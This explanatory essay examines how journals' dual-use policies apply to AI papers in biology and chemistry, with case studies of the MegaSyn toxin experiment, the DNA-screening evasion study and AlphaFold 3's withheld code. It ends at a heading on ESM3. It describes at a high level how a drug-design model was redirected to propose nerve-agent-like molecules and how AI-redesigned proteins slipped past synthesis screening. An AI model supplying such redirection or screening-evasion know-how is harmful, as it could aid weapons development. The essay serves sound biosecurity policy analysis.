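# Journals' dual-use policies and how editors apply them to AI papers in biology and chemistry

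## What the journals' policies require

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. Much of biology and chemistry fits that description. Knowing how a virus spreads helps people who make vaccines, but it could in principle also help someone who wants to spread it. Journals have to decide whether to publish such work and in how much detail, and some have written policies for this over the past two decades or so. Those policies grew largely out of worries about dangerous microbes in laboratories. Editors now also have to apply them to papers in which an AI model designs proteins or molecules and no one does laboratory experiments.

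Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a much smaller category than dual-use research. Official policies define it as dual-use research that someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the US policies of 2012 and 2014 covered government-funded research only if it both used one of 15 listed agents or toxins and belonged to one of seven listed categories of experiment. Several experts complained to the National Academies' committee that this was both too broad and too narrow, since some work with the listed microbes is harmless and some work outside the lists is worrying.

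Scientists often use the term more loosely. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, applied it to any beneficial life-science research whose results a malicious person could misuse. They also thought the concept had failed in its main purpose of clearly identifying the research that needs extra scrutiny.

### How journals came to have policies

The anthrax letters sent after the September 11, 2001 attacks made the question urgent for American microbiologists. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes journals in the field, urged the National Academy of Sciences to convene publishers, scientists, security experts and officials, who met in Washington on January 9, 2003. A group of editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day, which led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific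 Publication and Security* (2003).

Only 16 of the 32 people named on the statement are listed as serving editors, among them the editors of Nature, Science and PNAS, though The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* credited it to "32 journal editors". The others include research scientists, officers of scientific societies, officials from the White House science office and the Department of Energy, a fellow of a Washington think tank, and the head of the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom. So government officials were involved in journal policy from the start, though the statement was not binding.

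Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information is too risky to publish, but they admitted that they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". The *Preamble Statement* called on journals to set up a process for reviewing papers containing such information. If an editor found that the potential harm outweighed the benefit, the paper "should be modified, or not be published". The signatories also insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. These two commitments can conflict, because the detail a colleague needs to repeat an experiment may be the detail an editor would want to cut.

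In 2011 editors at Science and Nature publicly faced this problem with two papers on laboratory-modified H5N1 bird flu viruses, submitted by groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States. The modified viruses could pass through the air between ferrets, a common animal model for human influenza. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended leaving details of the methods out of the papers and giving them only to people with a proven need to know.

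But it was unclear who would decide who had such a need. One laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* recounts that no authority was able and willing to control distribution. A World Health Organization panel then supported full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the board reviewed them again and recommended publishing the revised versions. Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the board, put it more bluntly at an April 2025 workshop, saying that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health did not heed the original advice to withhold the mutations. His account is recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

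In 2012, Nature's editors decided that, as a rule, they would not cut key findings from a paper or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, the journal's editor, explained why to the National Academies committee in 2016. He said redaction stops other scientists from checking a result and building on it. Selective sharing also needs someone to hold the data, someone to choose the recipients, and a way for a university or public health laboratory to keep the material confidential. Campbell thought these arrangements were infeasible in practice. ASM instead set up a standing committee to examine difficult papers.

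### The rules as written

The table below compares four publishers. The entries for Springer Nature, which publishes the Nature journals, come from its *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Those for PLOS, a nonprofit open-access publisher, come from its *Ethical Publishing Practice* as it stood in November 2026. The entries for the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) combine its *Editor Checklist*, last updated in July 2022, with the account of its 16 journals in *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023). For Science, the author declaration comes from an article of about 2011 in Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, and the rest comes from what Valda Vinson, an editor at Science, and other speakers said at the 2025 workshop.

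| Publisher | What authors declare | Who checks | When outside experts come in | What the journal may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | DURC status, where regulations exist; if the study is DURC, the approving authority and reference number | Editors | When the publisher believes concerns may arise; it may require a peer review of the dual-use risk | Decline a paper; correct, retract or remove a published one |
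| Science | Possible DURC in their own work (about 2011) | Editors | In borderline cases | Decide case by case; has limited the detail in a paper |
| PLOS | DURC status; the committee that approved the study; any approval number | Staff at submission, then editors and reviewers | No fixed trigger; PLOS may refer a paper to its Dual Use Committee | Reject a paper; reduce the risk from a published one; contact the authors' institution |
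| ASM | The checklist puts its questions to editors | Keyword software and editors, then the editor-in-chief | A flagged paper may go to a committee with current and former NSABB members | Request changes; publish with an editorial |

Springer Nature's policy covers any manuscript whose information "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to health, security, crops, animals or the environment, and it mentions nuclear and chemical threats as well as biological ones. The publisher will publish such information only if the benefits outweigh the risks, and it expects to find "only very rarely" that they don't.

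Authors have to report whether their study is "subject to consideration as dual use research of concern", but only "where relevant regulations exist". Authors whose work falls outside every regulation should still be aware of dual-use concerns and take steps to minimize misuse, but the policy does not require them to tell the editor what those concerns are.

PLOS uses firmer wording. Authors are "obligated to disclose" DURC status when they submit, and the policy has no clause about relevant regulations. The obligation still depends on the official category, because PLOS also asks for the name of the "Institutional Review Entity or equivalent" that approved the study. An institutional review entity is the local committee that US policy makes responsible for DURC.

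Authors submitting to Science complete a similar item in the Materials Design Analysis Reporting (MDAR) checklist, a form on which life scientists record where their paper gives details of materials, methods and approvals. If DURC regulations apply to the study, the authors state which authority approved it and give the reference number. Otherwise they mark the item as not applicable.

The American Society for Microbiology's checklist comes closest to a test that an editor could apply line by line. One question is whether the manuscript focuses on any select agent, meaning a microbe or toxin on the US government's list of dangerous ones. Seven more concern the experiments, such as whether they make a pathogen more virulent or transmissible, or help it escape the immune system. These questions suit a virology paper, but an editor can truthfully answer no to all seven for a paper with no experiments.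 The checklist does mention computer code in its section on data availability, where editors check whether authors have said how readers can get it.

Springer Nature's policy, PLOS's policy and ASM's checklist do not mention AI or computational work as a possible source of danger. PLOS has a long section on AI, but it covers only the use of AI tools by authors, reviewers, editors and the publisher. Authors must disclose the tools they used, for example, and reviewers may not upload manuscripts to such tools. Publishers and editors did discuss AI as one of the challenges for dual-use review at a World Health Organization meeting in September 2025, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. The report's conclusions include a need for more expertise in emerging fields and better management of sensitive data and code.

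### How editors use the rules

ASM's process is the best documented. Software first scans each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of select agents, and people go through a set of questions about its dual-use potential. Reviewers can also raise concerns. At the time of the Science Editor article, they could alert the editor by ticking a box on ASM's review form. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief and sometimes on to the Responsible Publications Committee, which ASM created after the H5N1 dispute.

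Gordon and colleagues reported that, as of February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with accompanying editorials. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop in April 2025 that there had still been no rejections, but that ASM had asked authors to make changes. The two accounts are consistent if the changes involved wording or context rather than deleted results, or if they came after the 2023 study. The lack of rejections could mean that the committee fixes problems by negotiation, that it sees few serious problems, or that it lets too much through.

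Other journals have a similar record. Campbell told the National Academies committee that Nature sought a technical assessment of the risk for six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none of them because of that risk. The committee's report also cites a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries. Only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and none reported refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds, although about three quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider such risks.

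Almost every policy lets editors refuse a paper, but they hardly ever seem to do so. Even the famous disputes ended in publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, the work on the bird flus H5N1 and H7N1, and the synthesis of horsepox virus. In each case, the editors and advisory bodies involved ultimately favored publishing.

Many journals have had no written dual-use policy. In a 2011 survey cited by the National Academies, 7.7% of the 155 journals that responded had one. The figure is old, and it is not very precise because only 39% of the journals approached responded.

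PLOS has a Dual Use Committee that weighs the risks and benefits of publishing papers the publisher refers to it. Under its policy, PLOS "may" refer concerns to the committee, but the policy sets no threshold for doing so. It also doesn't identify the committee's members or describe its past decisions, so outsiders cannot compare the committee's record with ASM's.

An editor can also decide how to handle a paper without a specific policy. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described such a case at the 2025 workshop, according to the National Academies. Researchers had sent Science a paper on gene drives built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A gene drive is a genetic element that offspring inherit more often than they would by chance, so it can spread through a wild population. The editor, Barbara Jasny, was concerned about the implications but had no specific policy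 to follow. She consulted several experts, including people in federal law enforcement, and chose to limit the information that Science published. At Nature, by contrast, Véronique Gebala considered the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided against any limits.

Oye thought that having attentive editors work things out with authors was "not a bad way of doing it", as long as both were trustworthy. That seems right for the gene-drive paper, whose editor saw the problem, but it is less reassuring for papers whose editors see nothing to worry about. Vinson said that Science consults several experts on each borderline case, but also that "we don't really have a good general solution."

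### A protein-design model under the rules

In a hypothetical case, a group at an American university trains an AI model that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. The group uses public data, evaluates the designs entirely by computer, and wants to publish the model and its code. The researchers hope the model will lead to new medicines, but someone else might use it to look for harmful proteins. This research is in silico, meaning it is done by computation, without handling biological or chemical material.

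If the group submits to PLOS, the authors must disclose whether the study is subject to consideration as DURC. The US policies of 2012 and 2014 would not cover it, because it used no listed agent and included no listed experiment. The US government has rescinded its 2024 policy. The authors can therefore complete the form truthfully by answering no and giving no approving committee or approval number.

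Springer Nature journals require even less of authors. The duty to disclose applies where relevant regulations exist, and none exist in this case. Authors should still consider misuse and try to reduce it, and conscientious ones might write a paragraph about it, but they can meet the disclosure requirement without one.

Further review depends on someone noticing a possible risk. PLOS checks manuscripts for potential risks at submission and expects editors and reviewers to raise concerns. Springer Nature can consult experts once it believes that concerns may arise. If a reviewer writes to the editor about misuse, both publishers can act whether or not a regulation applies, because their tests of risk and benefit don't depend on one. The PLOS committee could review the paper, or Springer Nature could commission a separate review of the risk.

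The reviewers, though, will probably be people who know about protein structure and machine learning. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that most people who review papers for such risks "don't know, really, what the concerns are". That is one expert's judgment, but Imperiale has sat on the federal board and knows ASM's process well. The judgment is also consistent with the survey, in which 11 of 127 chief editors had any experience of biosecurity review.

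The obvious fix is to ask authors a broader question, about possible misuse instead of regulatory status. But Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University, who chaired the workshop with Vinson, observed that all in silico research might have some dual-use potential, while only a small portion raises clear concerns. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology argued that computer designs are only hypotheses until someone makes them in a laboratory. If they are right, a question broad enough to catch the imagined model would also flag a great many harmless papers, and someone would have to sort through them. Still, editors learn almost nothing about a computational paper from the present questions, since authors can truthfully answer no for both the safest model and the most dangerous one.

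The gap predates AI protein design. In 2005 a paper modeled the deliberate contamination of a milk supply with a toxin, using theory alone. Imperiale and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman later cited it to the National Academies committee as an example of a growing kind of research, typically done outside settings where biosafety and biosecurity reviews are routine, by people unfamiliar with the history of biosafety rules. The same report also includes a point in favor of openness from some experts, who have suggested that later technical information made the paper look less useful to an attacker than it first had, and that this was learned only because a broad technical audience could read the paper.

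## The MegaSyn paper at Nature Machine Intelligence, 2022

In March 2022 Nature Machine Intelligence, a Springer Nature journal, published an account of a real experiment that fell into the same gap. The experiment used an AI model to look for poisons and was done entirely by computer.

Two of the four authors, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. The company's AI model, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules that might make good drugs and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company for a talk on how people could misuse such software. The company had never considered the question, though it had worked on neurotoxins and Ebola. Ekins and Urbina decided to have MegaSyn look for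 toxic molecules similar to VX, a nerve agent that is one of the deadliest chemical weapons ever made.

According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the experiment took some programming, public data, a 2015 Mac and less than six hours of computing. MegaSyn generated about 40,000 molecules. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, even though these nerve agents were not in the training data. Many of the others were new, and the team's software predicted that some were more toxic than VX.

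Ekins and Urbina didn't make or test any of the molecules, or check whether a chemist could make them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but did not show that the proposed molecules are toxic. That seems right, although the reappearance of VX is some evidence that the search was heading towards real poisons.

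"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" describes the experiment in a comment, a short article meant to start a discussion. Two experts on dual-use research co-wrote it: Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute behind the conference. The format made the editors' job easier because a comment, unlike a research article, can leave out the detail other scientists would need to repeat the work. The published text omits parts of the method, though the reviewers could see them.

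### How the comment got published

Ekins gave his account of the paper's history soon afterwards in a post on his website, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* He and his coauthors first sent the comment to Science because they thought it was of general interest. Science rejected it at triage, when editors decide which submissions deserve a closer look. Ekins gave no reason for the decision, and journals reject most papers for reasons unrelated to security, so we can infer little from the rejection about how dangerous Science's editors thought the work was.

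The authors then submitted the paper to Nature Machine Intelligence and went through several rounds of comments from reviewers and editors. The journal thanked two reviewers by name: Gisbert Schneider, who works on computer-aided drug design, and Carina Prunkl, who had written in the same journal about AI researchers' statements on the wider impact of their work. Ekins thought the editors had also "probably" taken advice on the implications. Springer Nature's policy allows for a separate review of the dual-use risk, but it is unclear from his account whether the editors asked for one.

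The authors left some details out of the comment before they submitted it. The journal and the reviewers asked them to remove many more, and Ekins found it hard to meet these requests without making the comment too vague to be useful.

Ekins added in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, his slides for a National Academies workshop in April 2025, that publication took five months and that Spiez Laboratory had reviewed and approved the comment before submission. Spiez has the expertise in chemical weapons that journal reviewers often lack. But Invernizzi worked there, so its approval was not fully independent. The approval also came after the experiment. Ekins said that because he owned the company, he was its oversight. According to the National Academies summary of the workshop, no one had weighed the benefits and risks before the company ran the model.

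The US dual-use policies would not have filled that gap, even though the National Institutes of Health had paid for some of the company's software development. The policies covered only listed biological agents and toxins, and VX is a synthetic chemical.

The comment went online earlier than planned. Ekins had expected an embargo, under which journalists see a paper in advance and agree to hold their stories until a set date. Instead, the authors learned it was out when blogs covered it. Ekins wrote that the journal made it free to read for a month to make up for the mistake.

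The workshop summary gives a different account, saying that despite reviews and censorship, the article was "unintentionally published online" and was open-access for a month. Ekins's two accounts show that the editors had already decided to publish the comment and that the mistake was the timing. His slides call the publication accidental but explain this as "released before authors were told", and his 2022 post calls it premature. The month refers to free access on the journal's site. The comment is still part of the journal, and anyone can read the author manuscript in PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical papers.

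The dates of the early coverage are consistent with a surprise release. Justin Hendrix covered the comment on March 15 in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*. King's College London, Lentzos's university, did not publish its own announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, until March 24.

Nearly all of this history comes from Ekins, who had reasons to stress the authors' caution and the journal's error. The editors might well explain the redactions and the early release differently.

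The editors had just spent months removing details from the comment because they worried about who might read them, and then made it free to read as an apology for the mistake. That makes sense only if they thought the redacted version was safe for any reader.

### The editorial and the letters

In April, the month after the comment came out, the journal followed up with an editorial called "Tackling the perils of dual use in AI". By then the story had spread through the press. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) quotes the editorial's "urgent question" of how to balance "keeping science open and preventing misuse or malicious repurposing".

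The April issue also carried *The perils of machine learning in designing new chemicals and materials* (Shankar and Zare, 2022), a two-page piece whose title extends the concern well beyond drugs. In June the journal published a skeptical reply by Marc-Michael Blum, *No chemical killer AI (yet)*. In July it published *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a one-page letter by the MegaSyn paper's four authors.

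This exchange is a point in favor of publishing. The paper made an alarming claim, and specialists answered it in the same journal within a few months. If the authors had instead briefed officials in private, Blum might have had nothing to reply to.

Ekins and his coauthors set out their recommendations more fully in another journal in February 2023. Ekins lists ten recommendations in his slides, including that papers should disclose their potential for dual use. This requirement would go further than the policies of Springer Nature and PLOS, because it would apply to papers like the MegaSyn paper, which no regulation covered.

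### Was the danger real?

Blum's main objection was that nobody needs new nerve agents. He repeated it in his chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025). He argues that existing agents are already toxic enough, and that developing and testing a new one would probably waste an attacker's resources, especially if the attacker has no state backing.

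Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the chance of an AI-designed chemical weapon ever becoming a practical threat was "very, very low". Toxicity is only one of the things a weapon needs, and he said no model could reliably predict whether a molecule would be feasible and affordable to make. That last argument depends on the software of 2022, so it may not hold for long. He also worried that the publicity would lead to rules that hindered honest chemists without stopping anyone else.

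Other outside experts were divided. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programs had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology helps make weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins said that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

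The investor Vijay Pande made a simpler criticism in 2023, arguing that molecules are easily toxic, so an AI model that finds toxic ones is nothing new or scary. Blum considers this misleading because chemical weapons are extremely toxic and also have physical properties that make them usable. During the Cold War, states produced fewer than ten agents in significant quantities. He infers that designing a chemical weapon may be as hard as designing a drug. This answers Pande well, but it also makes the 40,000 molecules less frightening. Most molecules that a computer proposes as drugs never become drugs, and by Blum's reasoning most of MegaSyn's molecules would fail as weapons too.

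Blum still called the speed of the search "a clear cause for concern" and thinks AI could help people who want chemical weapons in ways other than designing new molecules. He also noted that there were no real cases from which to judge the risk.

The press often left out these qualifications. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, quoted the sentence about the 40,000 molecules but inserted "new" in brackets, although the 40,000 included VX and other known weapons. In the Asimov Press article *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil, then training as a doctor and cancer researcher, complained about "doomsday headlines" from Vice to the Financial Times. Ekins thought the war in Ukraine had drawn extra attention to the comment.

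The critics' best argument against publishing is probably that specialists already knew what the comment said. Von Csefalvay wrote that just about anyone who had done this kind of drug design knew that a model built to avoid toxic molecules could be made to generate them. But Ekins's company had spent years building such models and, by its own account, had never thought about misuse. People can know that something is possible without asking whether they should guard against it. The comment was aimed at companies in that position, which may have needed a warning even if the method was obvious.

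Sam Weiss Evans noted in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the company realized the danger only because a Swiss security conference happened to invite it, and by then the product already existed. Most companies never get such an invitation. The experts at the conference had already heard about the experiment, so publication mainly brought it to a much larger audience, including other drug-design companies and people who might want to copy the experiment.

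### What the redactions could do

The authors used public data, and their software resembled programs that anyone could download. The published comment also stated the central idea, as any version of the warning would have had to. So the redactions could not stop a skilled chemist with programming experience from trying something similar. According to the National Academies, Lynda Stuart said more generally at the 2025 workshop that if scientists release a model but withhold some of its data, a determined person can retrain it on other data, while honest users are left with a less useful tool.

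Withholding the details and the molecules could still hinder people with less skill. Ekins wrote in 2022 that people had emailed him asking for the molecules and that he would never share them. According to the workshop summary, by 2025 he was describing contact from people who wanted to use the technology for malicious purposes, including designing chemical weapons, and he refused them as well.

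These requests count against the decision to publish, because the comment brought the idea to the attention of people who wanted to misuse it. They also suggest that withholding the list of molecules did some good. Someone who could rebuild the model would have little reason to write to its owner, so the people who wrote were probably the ones the missing list could stop. But people who managed without help would not have told Ekins.

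Reinhold and colleagues include Blum's observation that no one else could study how toxic the molecules really were, because the authors withheld them. A skeptic could argue that most of them were useless but had no way to check. The redactions therefore prevented scrutiny that might have weakened the comment's most alarming claim, that thousands of the molecules were deadlier than VX.

Editors have few other options once the data are public. They can limit further detail to readers whose identity and purpose have been checked, but this doesn't restrict material that anyone can already download. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* focuses on the data themselves, on the grounds that anyone with a computer and basic coding skills can now do machine learning in chemistry. Censoring data is up to the people who run databases, and journal editors have little say in it.

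### Ekins's second thoughts

Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American in 2022 that the authors' ethical intuition had been "exactly right". He said that once they had shown the threat might be real, they had an obligation to take the work no further. He was praising their decision to stop the experiment, which is separate from their decision to publish it.

By April 2025 Ekins was less comfortable with having published the work. He told the workshop that he probably would not have published it if he had foreseen the consequences, and acknowledged that it may have crossed a line once it became public. His opinion deserves weight because he read the requests himself and knows better than any outsider what the authors withheld.

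Still, many of the consequences Ekins lists are what someone issuing a warning would hope for. The authors briefed the White House science office in the month the comment came out. By June they had spoken to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and had been invited to a workshop involving the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Ekins also lists a phone call from the FBI. In his slides, he acknowledges that publishing increased engagement with dual-use issues, then asks, "should it have even happened?"

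The journal's decision to publish looks defensible on the public evidence. Specialists could already have used the method, the molecules stayed private, and the warning reached governments and companies that had not been thinking about misuse. The decision would look much worse if one of the people who wrote to Ekins later succeeded without him, and nobody can rule that out.

In his slides, he also tells researchers to ask, before they start, "Should the work even be done?" The editors of Nature Machine Intelligence had no chance to ask this beforehand, because the 40,000 molecules were already on the company's computer when the comment reached them.

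## Restricted data and withheld code at Science and Nature

Authors have less room to leave out details in a research article than in a comment like the MegaSyn one. Journals normally expect them to share the data and code behind a result so that other scientists can check it and build on it. According to the National Academies, Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University and PLOS Computational Biology told the April 2025 workshop that 98% of published studies share their code. That sounds too high for journals in general, and he may have meant computational biology or his own journal.

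The dangerous part of an AI paper, though, may be its data and code. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory warned at the workshop that models of how diseases spread could be misused, especially because most journals require researchers to release their models or code.

Valda Vinson of Science described three kinds of exception to the usual rule:

- **Intellectual property.** Authors may want to keep their code proprietary. Journals often don't accept this as a sufficient reason, and the data generally become available even if the code doesn't.
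- **Privacy.** Authors may have to anonymize patients' records, or leave out where an endangered species lives.
- **Biosecurity.** Editors usually decide these cases one at a time.

Vinson said journals lack "a good general solution" for borderline biosecurity cases. Six months later, Science published a paper that tried out a possible solution.

### The paper on DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. On October 2, 2025, Science published "Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools", by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues. They found that toxins and viral proteins redesigned with AI could get past the software, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. After an update, the software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous designs, according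 to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University thought the risk was serious, but said that getting from a computer design to a working toxin is "far from a simple process". Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire said the finding was something to be aware of but not alarmed about. Both comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*.

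### Two years from discovery to publication

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Wittmann, a scientist at the company, found the weakness in 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought their write-up to the workshop. Horvitz told The Tech that McKelvey said, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

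The team then borrowed a practice from cybersecurity, in which people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before telling the public. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz wrote that the team worked confidentially with DNA companies and other partners for ten months. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. The team spent the following months checking whether the fixes worked for a wider range of proteins.

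Around July 2024, the researchers described the flaw to the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 DNA companies and other organizations, and told them where to get the updated software. In December, ten months before the Science paper came out, they made the flaw public in a preprint, a paper posted before peer review.

The team found it harder to agree on what to publish than to fix the software. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts about information hazards, which are risks that arise when true information becomes known. Some urged full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted the team to withhold information.

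James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, co-wrote the paper. According to the National Academies, he told the workshop in April 2025 that reviewers' judgments had varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because information was removed until everyone was satisfied. Diggans was talking about the earlier report, so he probably meant the experts who assessed its hazards, not Science's peer reviewers.

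If every reviewer has to be satisfied, the most nervous one effectively decides what readers see. Reviewers' fears were also hard to disprove. Diggans pointed out that the team couldn't make the proteins in a laboratory to find out whether they would be "excellent weapons". He wanted the field to agree on a vocabulary and on formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

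Science's peer reviewers, however, asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld, Horvitz said on the podcast. The Tech reported that Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study. The two accounts are consistent if the reviewers' complaints led to the rejection.

The authors' solution was managed access, which means giving data, code or models only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. It is called tiered access when the checks are stricter for more hazardous material. The public version also became more informative. Tessa Alexanian, another author, said "a lot of information got added back in" between the preprint and the Science paper.

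### Who gets the restricted material

Alexanian works for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the Geneva nonprofit that runs the scheme. Researchers who want the restricted material apply to IBBIS, stating who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive any material.

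The researchers set the tiers by asking how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, compared with what that person could already get or make. This allowed them to publish some material they might otherwise have held back. They sorted the rest into three tiers: the redesigned protein sequences, the sequences along with whether the screening software caught them, and the code.

Alexanian said most applicants should be able to get access. The authors based the checks on those that DNA companies already use for their customers, and focused on what should disqualify an applicant. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and a recognizable institution, or a good explanation for not having one. If IBBIS turns them down, it gives its reasons and they can reply.

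The restrictions can be lifted if the risks subside, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the program in perpetuity, an idea it took from a Stanford University study of AI that is meant to run for a hundred years.

This arrangement largely answers Philip Campbell, who thought after the H5N1 dispute that selective sharing was infeasible. IBBIS holds the data and chooses the recipients, and the agreements at least oblige them to keep the material confidential. But a signed agreement can't prevent a leak, and a university might still struggle to keep the files private.

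Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, told the workshop that managed access is too expensive for academic researchers and small startups. Yassif wanted governments to help pay for it. Unlike Microsoft, most laboratories that found a similar weakness could not endow a program for one paper.

The scheme is also not fully independent of the authors. Alexanian is an author, and the endowment came from the company whose employees led the study. A scientist who suspected that the paper exaggerated the danger would have to ask the authors' partner for the data needed to prove it. Giving reasons for refusals is a safeguard, but a right of appeal to someone outside the project would be a better one.

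Microsoft says this is, to its knowledge, the first time a leading scientific journal has "formally endorsed" tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. It credits Vinson, Michael Funk and editor-in-chief Holden Thorp at Science. Most details of how the arrangement came about are from the authors, who naturally present it as a success. The editors may have had reservations that don't appear in these accounts.

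Some evidence suggests that the scheme has lasted. In July 2026, many of the same researchers published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), in a Frontiers journal. It describes its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and tells readers to request access through IBBIS. The arrangement has therefore reached a second journal, though the follow-up doesn't show that a separate group of researchers has used it. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to other people about similar arrangements for their data.

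Figures on how many researchers have applied, how many were given access and how long they waited would be more useful. Microsoft's post and the podcast date from the month of publication, which was too early for such figures. Without them, it is hard to tell whether IBBIS is giving researchers access in practice or running a system that is hard to get into and that few people try to use.

Wittmann said the team spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to put in the paper and how to release it. He hoped other teams would need less time. The delay probably did little harm here, because the companies already had the fix. But Diggans noted that the AI tools used in the study were two years old by then, and he wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months. That would be impossible if each round took as long to publish as the first.

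### AlphaFold 3 without its code

When a paper presents a new AI model, the model is the main result, so other scientists may have little to check if the authors withhold it. Nature faced this problem in May 2024, when it published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including DNA. At first, outside researchers could use it only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day and restricted which molecules they could study.

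Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center peer-reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code but didn't get it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind* (2024). He and other scientists then wrote a letter of protest to Nature. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed it, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

The paper did include pseudocode, which outlines a program but can't itself be run on a computer. According to the letter, turning it into working code would take months, and even then researchers probably couldn't fully confirm that their copy matched the original, because access to the original was so limited.

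Nature responded to the criticism in an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024), about why it published the model without its code. Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor in chief, also told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors in decisions about data and code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing Nature's general practice and did not identify any particular danger in AlphaFold 3. An ASBMB opinion article, *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, nevertheless said that Skipper "appeared to suggest" that biosecurity and ethical concerns were the reason for withholding the code.

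Nature said it considers biosecurity, but DeepMind's stated reason for withholding the code was commercial. DeepMind said at first that the website struck the right balance between access for researchers and commercial interests, according to a Nature news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Vinson had said that journals often find commercial reasons insufficient.

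DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on November 11, 2024 (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Anyone could download the code for noncommercial use, but the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, were available only to academic scientists who asked for them. Goddard wrote that approval took two or three days.

That is also managed access, but its rules suit a company protecting its business better than one worried about weapons. They exclude drug companies with no harmful intent and admit people largely based on where they work. Biosecurity may still have played some part in the decision, since an identity check would deter some people who wanted to misuse the model.

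Science would not publish the DNA-screening paper until it included a way for other scientists to get the withheld material. Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code, which critics got six months later, after a public campaign aimed at the journal and after the company decided to release it.

### ESM3 and the missing viruses

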